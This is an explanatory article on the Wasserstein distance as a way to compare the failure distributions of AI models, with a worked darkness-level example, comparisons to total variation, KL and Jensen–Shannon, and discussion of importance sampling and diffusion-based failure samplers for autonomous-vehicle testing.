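# Using the Wasserstein distance to compare the failures and outputs of AI models

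## What the Wasserstein distance measures

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is pictured as a pile containing one unit of sand, the distance in its simplest form is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of moving any bit of sand is its amount times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is also called the optimal transport distance or the earth mover's distance.

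People who test AI models use the Wasserstein distance because many of their questions compare two distributions. They may want to know whether a model's failures moved to new conditions after fine-tuning (further training on new data), whether two chatbots answer the same prompts differently, or whether a driving simulator reproduces what real cars do. Counting errors doesn't answer these questions, because two models can fail equally often under quite different conditions.

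### Moving probability between darkness levels

An invented example is enough to show how the distance works. Suppose a tester darkens photographs in five steps, from level 0 (untouched) to level 4 (nearly black), runs a vision model on them, and records the level of every photograph that the model gets wrong. The share of failures at each level is a probability distribution on a finite set: one non-negative number per level, with a total of 1. Let the original model have

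$$P = (0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.1),$$

so that 60% of its failures come at level 3 and none on untouched photographs. Two fine-tuned versions have

$$Q_1 = (0,\ 0.1,\ 0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.1), \qquad Q_2 = (0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.1).$$

(How often each model fails does not enter into these numbers. A model that fails on two photographs in a thousand and a model that fails on half of them can have the same $P$.)

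In both fine-tuned versions, 0.4 of the probability has moved away from level 3. It has moved to the adjacent level 2 in $Q_1$ and to level 0 in $Q_2$, so 40% of the failures in $Q_2$ now happen on undarkened photographs. Most testers would call $Q_2$ the bigger change, and a measure can reflect that only if it takes into account which levels are close to each other.

That information is the ground metric, a number $d(i,j)$ for every pair of outcomes. For the darkness levels the obvious choice is $d(i,j) = |i-j|$, which treats the five steps as equal. A ground metric has to obey the usual rules of a distance: $d(i,j)$ equals $d(j,i)$, it is zero when $i$ and $j$ are the same outcome and positive otherwise, and a detour through a third outcome never shortens the trip. (Outcomes that do not sit on a scale, such as words or driving manoeuvres, need more thought.)

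The other ingredient is a transport plan, also called a coupling, which is a table $\pi$ with a row for each outcome of $P$ and a column for each outcome of $Q$. The entry $\pi(i,j)$ is the amount of probability that goes from $i$ to $j$. The diagonal entries are the probability that stays where it is. A valid plan must satisfy two conditions, called the marginal constraints. Row $i$ must add up to $P(i)$, because everything at $i$ has to go somewhere, and column $j$ must add up to $Q(j)$, because $j$ has to end up with the probability that $Q$ assigns to it.

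A valid plan always exists, because $\pi(i,j) = P(i)\,Q(j)$ is one. It spreads the probability at each level over all the destinations in proportion to $Q$, regardless of distance. Between $P$ and $Q_2$, this plan moves probability an average of 1.66 levels. Another valid plan moves 0.4 from level 3 to level 0 and leaves the rest in place, for an average of $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ levels.

### The linear program

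The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, for any $p \ge 1$, comes from the cheapest valid plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big( \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\, d(i,j)^p \Big)^{1/p}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi(i,j) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \pi(i,j) = P(i), \qquad \sum_i \pi(i,j) = Q(j).$$

With $p = 1$, the quantity inside the brackets is probability times distance, which *Optimal Transport on Discrete Domains* (2018) describes as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Larger values of $p$ give disproportionate weight to probability that is moved a long distance.

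Textbooks also define the distance for continuous distributions, with integrals in place of the sums, but the finite version is the one that matters for most testing. Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, justify restricting the distance to finitely many outcomes because measurements are often already sorted into a finite number of bins. The restriction also makes the minimisation a linear program, meaning that the quantity being minimised and all the constraints are linear in the unknown entries of the table. With $n$ outcomes there are $n^2$ unknowns (25 in the darkness example) and $2n$ equality constraints, one of them redundant because the rows and the columns have the same total. Some optimal plan has at most $2n-1$ non-zero entries (nine in the example), so most of its table is zeros when $n$ is large.

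The optimal plan for turning $P$ into $Q_1$ moves 0.4 of the probability by one level, so $W_1(P,Q_1) = 0.4$. The optimal plan for $Q_2$ moves the same amount by three levels, so $W_1(P,Q_2) = 1.2$. The distance is measured in darkness levels, so failure probability must move an average of 1.2 levels to turn $P$ into $Q_2$.

The optimal plan does not show which failures went where, because nobody tracked individual failures and because more than one plan may achieve the minimum transport cost. For example, instead of sending 0.4 directly from level 3 to level 0, a plan can send 0.1 from level 1, 0.2 from level 2 and 0.1 from level 3 to level 0, and refill levels 1 and 2 with 0.1 and 0.2 from level 3. Both plans have a transport cost of 1.2. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, calls this the book-shifting problem, because one can shift a row of books one place along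 a shelf by moving every book one place or by moving a single book from one end to the other. Under $p = 2$, the direct plan has a transport cost of $0.4 \times 3^2 = 3.6$ and the second plan has a transport cost of 2.4. The second plan is optimal, so $W_2(P,Q_2) = \sqrt{2.4} \approx 1.55$.

### From Monge's earthworks to image search

In 1781, the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move soil from where workers dig it up to where they need it with the least total effort. As Peyré and Cuturi (2018) recount in *Computational Optimal Transport*, Tolstoi returned to the problem in the 1920s, and Hitchcock, Kantorovich and Koopmans in the 1940s, as a question of logistics, and George Dantzig solved it numerically in 1949 with the new methods of linear programming. Leonid Kantorovich supplied the modern formulation. Although he had the idea decades earlier, Roland Dobrushin named the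 distance in 1970 after Leonid Vaserstein, who had used it in a 1969 paper on large systems of automata. The German spelling "Wasserstein" became standard. Statisticians sometimes call it the Mallows distance, after a 1972 paper. The name "earth mover's distance" comes from computer vision, where Yossi Rubner, Carlo Tomasi and Leonidas Guibas used it in the late 1990s to search collections of images by comparing their colours.

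Kantorovich extended Monge's problem by allowing lumps of soil to split. Monge looked for a map, which sends all the soil at one place to one destination. This is a serious restriction when the lumps have unequal sizes. No map turns $P$ into $Q_2$, because the four undivided lumps of $P$ cannot fill the five levels that $Q_2$ occupies. A map from $P$ to $Q_1$ does exist, but it moves more soil than necessary. The lump of 0.6 at level 3 fits only at level 2, so the 0.2 already at level 2 has to move to level 3, and the total transport cost is 0.8. If lumps can split, 0.4 of the lump at level 3 moves to level 2 and everything else stays in place, so the cost is 0.4.

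Splitting mass also removes the asymmetry in Monge's version, where a map can exist in one direction but not the other. Exchanging the rows and columns of any plan from $P$ to $Q$ gives a plan from $Q$ to $P$.

### When it is a true metric, and how large it can get

$W_p$ satisfies the three rules of a metric whenever $p \ge 1$ and the ground metric $d$ does. Peyré and Cuturi prove this for the finite case. Two of the rules are easy to check. $W_p$ is symmetric because $d$ is. It is zero only for identical distributions, because if $P$ and $Q$ differ, some probability must lie off the diagonal of the table, where every entry has a positive cost.

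The triangle inequality takes a construction. Let $R$ be a third distribution, let $\pi$ be the best plan from $P$ to $R$, and let $\rho$ be the best plan from $R$ to $Q$. Glue them together: whatever $\pi$ delivers to outcome $k$ travels on in the proportions in which $\rho$ empties $k$. The amount that goes from $i$ to $j$ is then

$$\sigma(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\pi(i,k)\,\rho(k,j)}{R(k)},$$

leaving out any $k$ with $R(k) = 0$. This $\sigma$ satisfies the marginal constraints for $P$ and $Q$, so $W_p(P,Q)$ cannot exceed its cost. The triangle inequality for $d$, together with Minkowski's inequality (the triangle inequality for $p$-th power averages), bounds that cost by $W_p(P,R) + W_p(R,Q)$.

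Because the Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality, we can bound the total change over several updates without comparing the first and last versions directly. If each of five successive updates moves a model's failure distribution by at most 0.1, the five together move it by at most 0.5.

If the ground cost between two different outcomes is zero, $W_p$ can be zero for two different distributions. If the cost is higher in one direction than in the other, $W_p(P,Q)$ can differ from $W_p(Q,P)$. Without the $p$-th root in the definition, the triangle inequality can fail. For example, let $p = 2$ and consider three distributions that put all their probability at levels 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The squared cost is 1 from the first to the second, 1 from the second to the third, and 4 from the first to the third, which is more than $1 + 1$. Taking square roots gives distances of 1,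 1 and 2, which satisfy the inequality.

There is a ceiling on the distance too. Write $D$ for the diameter of the space, the largest ground distance between any two outcomes. Every entry of a plan costs at most $D^p$ per unit, and the entries add up to 1, so the total is at most $D^p$ and

$$W_p(P,Q) \le D.$$

The largest distance between two darkness levels is $D = 4$. The Wasserstein distance equals $D$ only when one distribution has all its failures at level 0 and the other has all its failures at level 4. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by $D$ gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.1 for $Q_1$ and 0.3 for $Q_2$ with $p = 1$. These numbers are easy to report, but readers can misread them because they depend on which levels the tester defined. If the tester had also defined a level 8 at which no model failed, $D$ would double and both numbers would halve, even though the failures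 were the same.

### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual

Every linear program that minimises a quantity has a dual, which is a maximisation with the same answer. Peyré and Cuturi explain the dual of the transport problem with a story about an operator who must move goods from warehouses to factories at the least cost. A vendor offers to do it for $f(i)$ per unit collected at warehouse $i$ and $g(j)$ per unit delivered to factory $j$. The operator can check the offer without finding the cheapest plan. If $f(i) + g(j)$ is no more than the direct shipping cost from $i$ to $j$ for every pair, the vendor's bill cannot exceed the cost of any plan. The vendor wants the highest bill that passes this check. Duality guarantees that this bill equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

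When $p = 1$ the shipping cost is the ground metric itself, and the two price lists collapse into one, with $g = -f$. The result is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \max_f \Big\{ \sum_i f(i)\,\big(P(i) - Q(i)\big)\ :\ |f(i) - f(j)| \le d(i,j)\ \text{for all } i, j \Big\}.$$

A function that gives each outcome a score is called 1-Lipschitz if the scores of any two outcomes differ by no more than the ground distance between them. $W_1$ is the largest gap between the average score under $P$ and the average score under $Q$ that any such function can produce.

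Half of the formula takes one line to prove. For any valid plan $\pi$ and any permitted $f$,

$$\sum_i f(i)\big(P(i)-Q(i)\big) = \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\big(f(i) - f(j)\big) \le \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,d(i,j),$$

so no scoring can beat any plan. The pleasant consequence is that a plan and a scoring with the same value certify each other. For $Q_2$, score each failure by its own darkness level. The average is 2.7 under $P$ and 1.5 under $Q_2$, a gap of 1.2. Since a plan with cost 1.2 is already on the table, both are optimal and there is nothing left to search. The same scoring gives 2.7 against 2.3 for $Q_1$, which confirms 0.4.

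In these two cases $W_1$ equals the change in the average darkness level, but the two can differ. For example, the distribution $(0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2)$ is $P$ with 0.1 moved from level 2 to level 1 and another 0.1 moved from level 3 to level 4. The average is still 2.7, but $W_1$ from $P$ is 0.2. One scoring that shows this difference gives 1 to levels 2 and 3 and 0 to levels 1 and 4. $W_1$ therefore measures spreading and bunching even when the average stays the same.

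The dual also lets us use the distance to bound differences in average harm. If the harm done by a failure changes by at most one unit per darkness level, the average harm per failure differs by at most 1.2 units between $P$ and $Q_2$, whatever the exact harm function is.

### Points on a line

For outcomes on a line there is no need for a linear program. Write $F_P(k) = P(0) + \dots + P(k)$ for the cumulative distribution, the share of failures at level $k$ or below. Then, with $n$ levels numbered from 0 and spaced one apart,

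$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-2} \big| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \big|.$$

This follows from how much mass must cross the boundary between level $k$ and level $k+1$. The share of mass at or below level $k$ is $F_P(k)$ under $P$ and must become $F_Q(k)$ under $Q$. At least $|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$ must therefore cross the boundary, and an efficient plan moves no more than that. Each unit of mass that crosses adds 1 to the total. If the levels are unevenly spaced, each difference is multiplied by the distance between level $k$ and level $k+1$.

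| Share of failures at or below | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Sum of gaps from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | – |
| $Q_1$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $Q_2$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |

$Q_1$ differs from $P$ by 0.4 at one boundary, and $Q_2$ differs from $P$ by 0.4 at each of three boundaries. $W_1$ is the sum of these gaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard way of comparing samples on a line, is the largest gap, so it is 0.4 in both cases.

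With raw observations the calculation is even more direct. Suppose that each model has produced ten failures in exactly the proportions above. Sort each list by level:

- $P$: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4
- $Q_2$: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4

Pairing the two lists in order gives differences of 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 12, and dividing by ten gives 1.2 again. The distance of order $p$ is the $p$-th root of the average of the $p$-th powers of the differences. Peyré shows why sorting works for every $p \ge 1$. If two pairs cross, so that the lower failure in one list goes with the higher failure in the other, exchanging partners never raises the sum of the $p$-th powers. Uncrossing every such pair leaves the lists paired in order, so no other pairing gives a smaller sum.

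Seventy observations can be matched with seventy others in more than $10^{100}$ ways, and sorting avoids searching through them. This shortcut works only on a line, though a variant exists for the circle. In two dimensions there is no order to sort by, so computing the distance requires other methods.

### Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon on the same example

Three other measures turn up constantly in work on AI models, and none of them involves a ground metric.

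The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. On a finite set it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is an average log-ratio of probabilities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares each distribution with the midpoint $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ of the two:

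$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,M).$$

With natural logarithms, the darkness example comes out as follows.

| Measure | $P$ and $Q_1$ | $P$ and $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KL($P$, $Q$) | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| KL($Q$, $P$) | 0.44 | infinite |
| JS | 0.105 | 0.191 |
| $W_1$ | 0.4 | 1.2 |

TV is 0.4 in both cases, because 0.4 of the probability has moved and TV does not depend on where it went. This is not a problem if the outcomes have no meaningful similarity, or if the tester cares about some particular event but cannot say in advance which. A TV of 0.4 guarantees that the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.4. TV also measures how well one can tell the models apart from a single failure. If the failure is equally likely to come from either model, the best possible guess about its origin is right with probability $(1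 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$.

TV is in fact a Wasserstein distance in disguise. Set the ground distance between any two different outcomes to 1, and the cheapest plan leaves in place all the probability that the distributions share and moves the rest at a flat rate, so that $W_1 = \mathrm{TV}$. (A warning for anyone who looks this up: Peyré and Cuturi define total variation without the factor of one half, and print this identity without it too. On the darkness example their formula gives 0.8, while the transport cost is 0.4.) The same reasoning pins $W_1$ between two multiples of TV for any ground metric. At least TV has to move, and every unit that moves travels at least the smallest ground distance $d_{\min}$ and at most the diameter:

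$$d_{\min}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ \le\ W_1(P,Q) \ \le\ D\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Here the limits are 0.4 and 1.6. $Q_1$ sits at the bottom of the range and $Q_2$ most of the way up.

KL is infinite for $Q_2$ against $P$ because $Q_2$ puts 0.4 on untouched photographs (level 0), where $P$ has nothing. This would be right if $P$ were exactly true of the original model, since a single failure at level 0 would then prove that the failures came from somewhere else. But a zero in a table of observed failures usually means only that the tester has not seen such a failure yet. The common remedy is to put a little probability into the empty cell, but KL then depends on how much is added. Moving 0.01 of $P$ from level 3 to level 0 makes KL($Q_2$, $P$) 1.26, while moving 0.0001 makes it 3.10. The same two changes lower $W_1$ from 1.2 to 1.17 and 1.1997, respectively.

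KL is still a good choice when the probabilities are known exactly and are never zero. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one, and KL is well suited to comparing two such lists. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), a guide to statistical validation for physicists who use machine learning, recommends KL-type divergences when densities are available and the question is about likelihood. KL is then exactly the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using $Q$ to describe data from $P$. However, it is not a metric, because it can change when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped and can violate the triangle inequality.

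Unlike KL, JS is always finite, because the midpoint $M$ is positive wherever either distribution is. It is never more than $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and is the same in both directions. Its square root, which is 0.32 for $Q_1$ and 0.44 for $Q_2$, is a true metric. Some authors call the square root the "Jensen–Shannon distance", so it helps to check which one a paper reports. JS suits a KL-style comparison when some cells are empty and there is no reason to call any two outcomes close.

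JS, unlike TV, is larger for $Q_2$ (0.191, up from 0.105), but only because level 0 was empty in $P$, not because it is farther away. Swapping the labels of levels 0 and 4 in both $P$ and $Q_2$ puts the level that was empty in $P$ next to level 3. This lowers $W_1$ from 1.2 to 0.4 but leaves JS, TV and both KL values unchanged. TV, KL and JS are all $f$-divergences, sums that compare $P(i)$ with $Q(i)$ one outcome at a time, so reordering the outcomes does not change them.

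The difference is clearest when two distributions have no outcome in common. TV is then 1 and JS is $\log 2$, whether the failures have moved by one level or by four. $W_p$ differs between a one-level and a four-level move. When each distribution puts all its probability on a single outcome, $W_p$ equals the ground distance between those outcomes.

$W_1$ is therefore the natural choice when some outcomes are meaningfully nearer to each other than others and the tester can justify a number for how near they are. Sommerfeld and Munk list this use of nearness first among the distance's advantages, and add that the transport can be drawn and inspected and that the distance matches human judgements of similarity very well. The last claim rests on work with images by Rubner and colleagues, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for the failures of an AI model under whatever ground metric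 a tester picks. The drawback of $W_1$ is that it always depends on the ground metric. If the step from level 0 to level 1 matters ten times as much as the others, because it separates daylight from dusk, then $d(i,j) = |i-j|$ is the wrong metric. Lengthening that step to ten leaves $W_1(P,Q_1)$ at 0.4 and raises $W_1(P,Q_2)$ from 1.2 to 4.8.

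## Defining the two failure distributions

The darkness example started with two finished distributions, but a tester comparing two real models has to build them first. The tester's choices can change the distance as much as the differences between the models can.

### Failures, causes and severities

Tests of vehicles and robots usually define failure by a threshold on a robustness score, such as the smallest gap between two cars during a simulated run. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as a failure when its robustness is at or below a chosen value. One of the paper's test systems, a pendulum, fails when it tips more than 30 degrees from vertical.

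The definition of failure determines which runs enter the distribution. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a self-driving truck by adding noise to its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. One set of 300 runs contained nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. In four of the collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. These runs therefore contain nine failures if all collisions count, 19 if near misses count too, and five if only avoidable collisions count. Both models need the same definition, or the distance between their failure distributions will partly measure the difference between definitions.

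The tester also has to choose what the distribution is over. A distribution over causes records the conditions under which the model failed, such as a darkness level or a sequence of sensor errors. A distribution over outputs records what the model did, such as the wrong label it gave or the path the vehicle took. A distribution over severities records how bad the result was, which Warner and colleagues measure by the squared relative speed at impact. The three can disagree. If two planners crash under exactly the same sensor errors, but one crashes at walking pace and the other at highway speed, their distance is zero over causes and large over severities. (Severities lie on a line, so the sorting shortcut works for them. It rarely works for causes or outputs.)

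### The mix of test conditions

Let $m(i)$ be the share of runs that take place under condition $i$, and let $e(i)$ be the probability that the model fails under that condition. The failure rate $r$ and the failure distribution $P$ are

$$r = \sum_i m(i)\,e(i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{m(i)\,e(i)}{r}.$$

The product $m(i)\,e(i)$ is a joint probability, that condition $i$ comes up and the model fails. Dividing by $r$ makes it conditional on failure.

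Delecki and colleagues use the same definition for continuous disturbances. Their $x$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, such as 200 time steps of sensor noise, with a known density $m(x)$, and the true failure distribution is

$$P(x) \ \propto\ m(x)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\rho(x) \le \rho_{\text{fail}}\big],$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the robustness of the run that $x$ produces. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, because the disturbance settles the outcome completely. If other things in the simulation are random too, a failure probability between 0 and 1 takes its place.

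The mix $m$ affects $P$ as much as the model does. Suppose the original vision model fails with probabilities $e = (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.01)$ at the five darkness levels. If the tester uses every level equally often, the failure distribution is $P = (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1)$, as before. If the photographs come in the proportions $(0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05, 0.1)$, $P$ becomes $(0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$. Although the model is the same, the $W_1$ distance between these two distributions is 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 between the original $P$ and $Q_1$.

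A condition that never occurs in the mix cannot appear in the failure distribution. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that the network succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When the car started with a small random velocity, the network failed about 16 times in a million.

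### Counts, weighted samples and search policies

The simplest way to estimate $P$ is to draw conditions from $m$, run the model and count the failures under each condition. Each condition's share of the failures needs no correction, but failures may be too rare to count. Warner and colleagues ran the truck planner 2,000 times with random noise, which took more than 26 hours, and saw no collisions. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction and needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions with vehicles coming from one of the four directions.

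With importance sampling, testers can find more failures in the same number of runs. They draw conditions from a search distribution $s$ that favours dangerous ones, then give each failure the weight $m(i)/s(i)$. Suppose they run 10,000 tests on the vision model, with 60% at level 3 and 10% at each other level. On average, they find 10, 20, 360 and 10 failures at levels 1 to 4. Without weighting, the estimated failure rate would be 4%, with 90% of failures at level 3. Applying weights of 1/3 at level 3 and 2 at the other levels changes the counts to 20, 40, 120 and 20. Each level's share of the failures now matches $P$, and the total of 200 in 10,000 gives the correct failure rate of 2%.

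To compute the weights, the tester must know both $m$ and $s$. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that testers of autonomous systems rarely have a reference distribution like $m$. Sinha and colleagues assume that they do, and move from $m$ to the failures in stages. At each stage they multiply $m$ by a factor that shrinks exponentially as a run's margin of safety grows, and they make this factor steeper with each stage. Multiplying the ratios between successive stages gives an estimate of the failure rate. They call this task "estimation" and contrast it with "falsification", which is the search for any failure, regardless of how often it happens.

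A learned search policy is a tool for falsification. Warner and colleagues trained one with adaptive stress testing, in which reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) teaches an adversary to choose the sensor noise. The adversary gets a higher reward for likelier noise and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. After training, the adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs with the planner that had no collisions in 2,000 random runs.

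The 94.6% figure reflects how the adversary searched for collisions. When Warner and colleagues raised the adversary's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001, its success rate against the same planner fell from 96% to 3%. The adversary's collisions also came from far less likely noise than those found by a diffusion-based sampler, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491.

The policy's preferences among conditions are no better as estimates of $P$, because the reward favours the most profitable failure over a representative spread. If all darkness levels are equally common, an adversary that earns one point per failure does best by always picking level 3 for the original model, level 2 for the model with $Q_1$ and level 0 for the model with $Q_2$. Comparing these choices gives distances of 1 and 3, where the true values are 0.4 and 1.2. Weighting cannot repair this, because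 a level that the adversary never tries has no failures to weight. If the policy still tries every condition with a known probability, its runs are importance samples and the tester can weight them. (A later section examines a study that uses a reinforcement-learning search.)

### Diffusion-based failure samplers

Delecki and colleagues try to generate failures in their natural proportions. They use a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data by removing random noise in many small steps. Training begins with disturbances drawn from $m$. The algorithm simulates them, ranks the runs by robustness and sets a threshold that a fixed fraction of the runs, 30% or 50%, fall below. It then uses the diffusion model to generate disturbances aimed at a robustness between that threshold and outright failure. After simulating these, it lowers the threshold and retrains the model on all runs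 so far that fall below it. The loop stops when the threshold reaches $\rho_{\text{fail}}$.

This loop never weights the samples by $m$, so the output may differ from the true failure distribution. Delecki and colleagues therefore compared the output with 1,000 true failures from random testing. For a simulated lunar lander, collecting these failures took two billion runs, or 520 days on a single processor core.

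Wang and colleagues extended the method to a junction where the starting positions and speeds vary, and trained a separate sampler for each direction from which the other vehicle can come. A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), explains that a single sampler for all four directions was soon training mostly on collisions with vehicles from the north, and missed the rest. Based on the true failure rates, if the directions are equally common, 87% of collisions involve a vehicle from the north and 0.2% one from the south. A distance between pooled failure distributions would therefore hardly change even if the southern failures changed completely. Comparing the models one direction at a time avoids this problem.

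Both groups judge their samplers by three numbers. The first is the share of generated runs that really are failures. The other two, density and coverage, come from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Around each of the $N$ true failures $X_i$, draw a sphere $B_i$ just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. With $M$ generated failures $Y_j$,

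$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i].$$

Density is high when the generated failures lie where true ones are common. Coverage is the fraction of true failures with a generated one nearby. Naeem and colleagues prove that a perfect sampler has an expected density of exactly 1 and an expected coverage that approaches $1 - 2^{-k}$ in large samples. Delecki and colleagues use $k = 5$, which gives a limit of 0.969.

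The first two rows below are from Delecki and colleagues, and the other four from Wang and colleagues. The last column is for the cross-entropy method, an older technique that fits bell-shaped distributions to the most dangerous runs found so far.

| Test | True failure rate | Generated runs that fail | Density | Coverage | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.00006% | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 | no failures found |
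| F-16 autopilot | 0.011% | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Junction, south | 0.00015% | 21% | 0.90 | 0.80 | no failures found |
| Junction, west | 0.0022% | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Junction, east | 0.009% | 1.6% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Junction, north | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion samplers cover more of the true failures in every test, although the west sampler still misses more than half. The share of generated runs that fail measures only how much simulation the sampler wastes. At the junction, this share is highest for the south, where true failures are rarest, and lowest for the north, where they are most common.

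A sampler can also raise that share by producing similar failures over and over. On the lunar lander, adaptive stress testing caused failures in 91% of runs but had a coverage of 0.03. When Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer compressed their 1,000-step sampler into a single step to make it faster, the share for the north rose from 0.5% to 2.3% and coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

### Density and coverage compared with a Wasserstein distance

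Density and coverage distinguish producing unrealistic failures from missing real ones, whereas a Wasserstein distance combines the two faults. Suppose half of the true failures cluster around severity 0 and half around severity 4. One sampler produces only the cluster at 0, and another produces only failures around severity 2, which never happen. Both are at a $W_1$ distance of about 2 from the truth. If the clusters are tight, the first has a density near 1 and a coverage near one half, and the second scores 0 on both. Naeem and colleagues also criticize the Fréchet Inception Distance for combining these two kinds of fault. This popular score for image generators is a Wasserstein distance between two fitted bell curves.

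However, density and coverage do not measure distance outside the spheres. If the second sampler produced failures around severity 40, it would still score 0 on both, but $W_1$ would rise to about 38. Density and coverage also require choosing a ground metric, as a Wasserstein distance does, because the spheres depend on it.

They also don't work well as absolute grades. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) runs simple checks on 12 measures of this kind, using artificial data for which the right behaviour is known. Density failed six of the 14 checks of basic purpose, and coverage failed nine. In some high-dimensional cases, density reached about 200 for distributions that did not match. All 12 measures missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. A Wasserstein distance estimated from samples can have the same problem, because chance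 differences in the other dimensions add to the distance between every pair of matched points. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes repaired versions of density and coverage.

Density and coverage are more informative than $W_1$ for checking a sampler, because they indicate whether it generates spurious failures or misses real ones. $W_1$ is useful for comparing two models because it measures the size of the shift between their failure distributions, which is what matters in that comparison.

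### Putting the failure rate back

If model A fails in 1% of runs and model B in 10%, but both have the failure distribution $P$, the distance between their failure distributions is 0, because dividing by the failure rate $r$ removes the only difference between them. Real systems can differ in both failure rate and failure distribution. Sinha and colleagues simulated two rocket designs landing in gusty wind and estimated that the second misses the landing pad about ten times as often as the first (24 times in 100,000 landings, against 2.3). The second design's failures are also more concentrated in one pattern of gusts.

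The simplest fix is to report the two failure rates next to the distance. Readers can then see whether the failure rate changed, the pattern of failures changed, or both.

If a single number is necessary, the tester can add a "no failure" point to the set of outcomes, at a ground distance $c$ from every failure. Model A then has 0.99 at the new point and $0.01\,P(i)$ at each level $i$, and model B has 0.90 and $0.10\,P(i)$. At least 0.09 has to leave the "no failure" point at a cost of $c$ per unit, and spreading it over the levels in proportion to $P$ completes the job, so

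$$W_1 = 0.09\,c.$$

For $p = 2$ the distance is $\sqrt{0.09}\,c = 0.3\,c$. The triangle inequality requires $c \ge D/2$, since otherwise going through "no failure" would be shorter than going directly between the two most distant failures. *On the Definiteness of Earth Mover's Distance* (2015) cites an equivalent condition from Pele and Werman, for a version of the distance that adds a penalty for differences in total mass. The value of $c$ can also vary between failures. *A Distance Measure for the Analysis of Polar Opinion Dynamics* (2015), which compares opinions across social networks, uses several extra points like "no failure", each with its own distance to the outcomes near it.

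The drawback is that when failures are rare, differences in their pattern add little to the distance. With $c = 2$, the smallest value allowed for the darkness levels, the distance between A and B is 0.18. Two models that both fail 1% of the time, one with pattern $P$ and the other with $Q_2$, are only $0.01 \times 1.2 = 0.012$ apart, even though 40% of the second model's failures are on untouched photographs.

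Unbalanced transport compares the failures without adding a point. Ordinary transport needs equal totals, but here the two totals are the failure rates. Let $A(i) = r_A P_A(i)$ and $B(j) = r_B P_B(j)$ be the joint probabilities of failing under each condition. Partial transport, the simplest unbalanced version, is

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,d(i,j) + c\Big[\sum_i A(i) + \sum_j B(j) - 2\sum_{i,j}\pi(i,j)\Big]$$

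$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi(i,j) \le A(i), \qquad \sum_i \pi(i,j) \le B(j).$$

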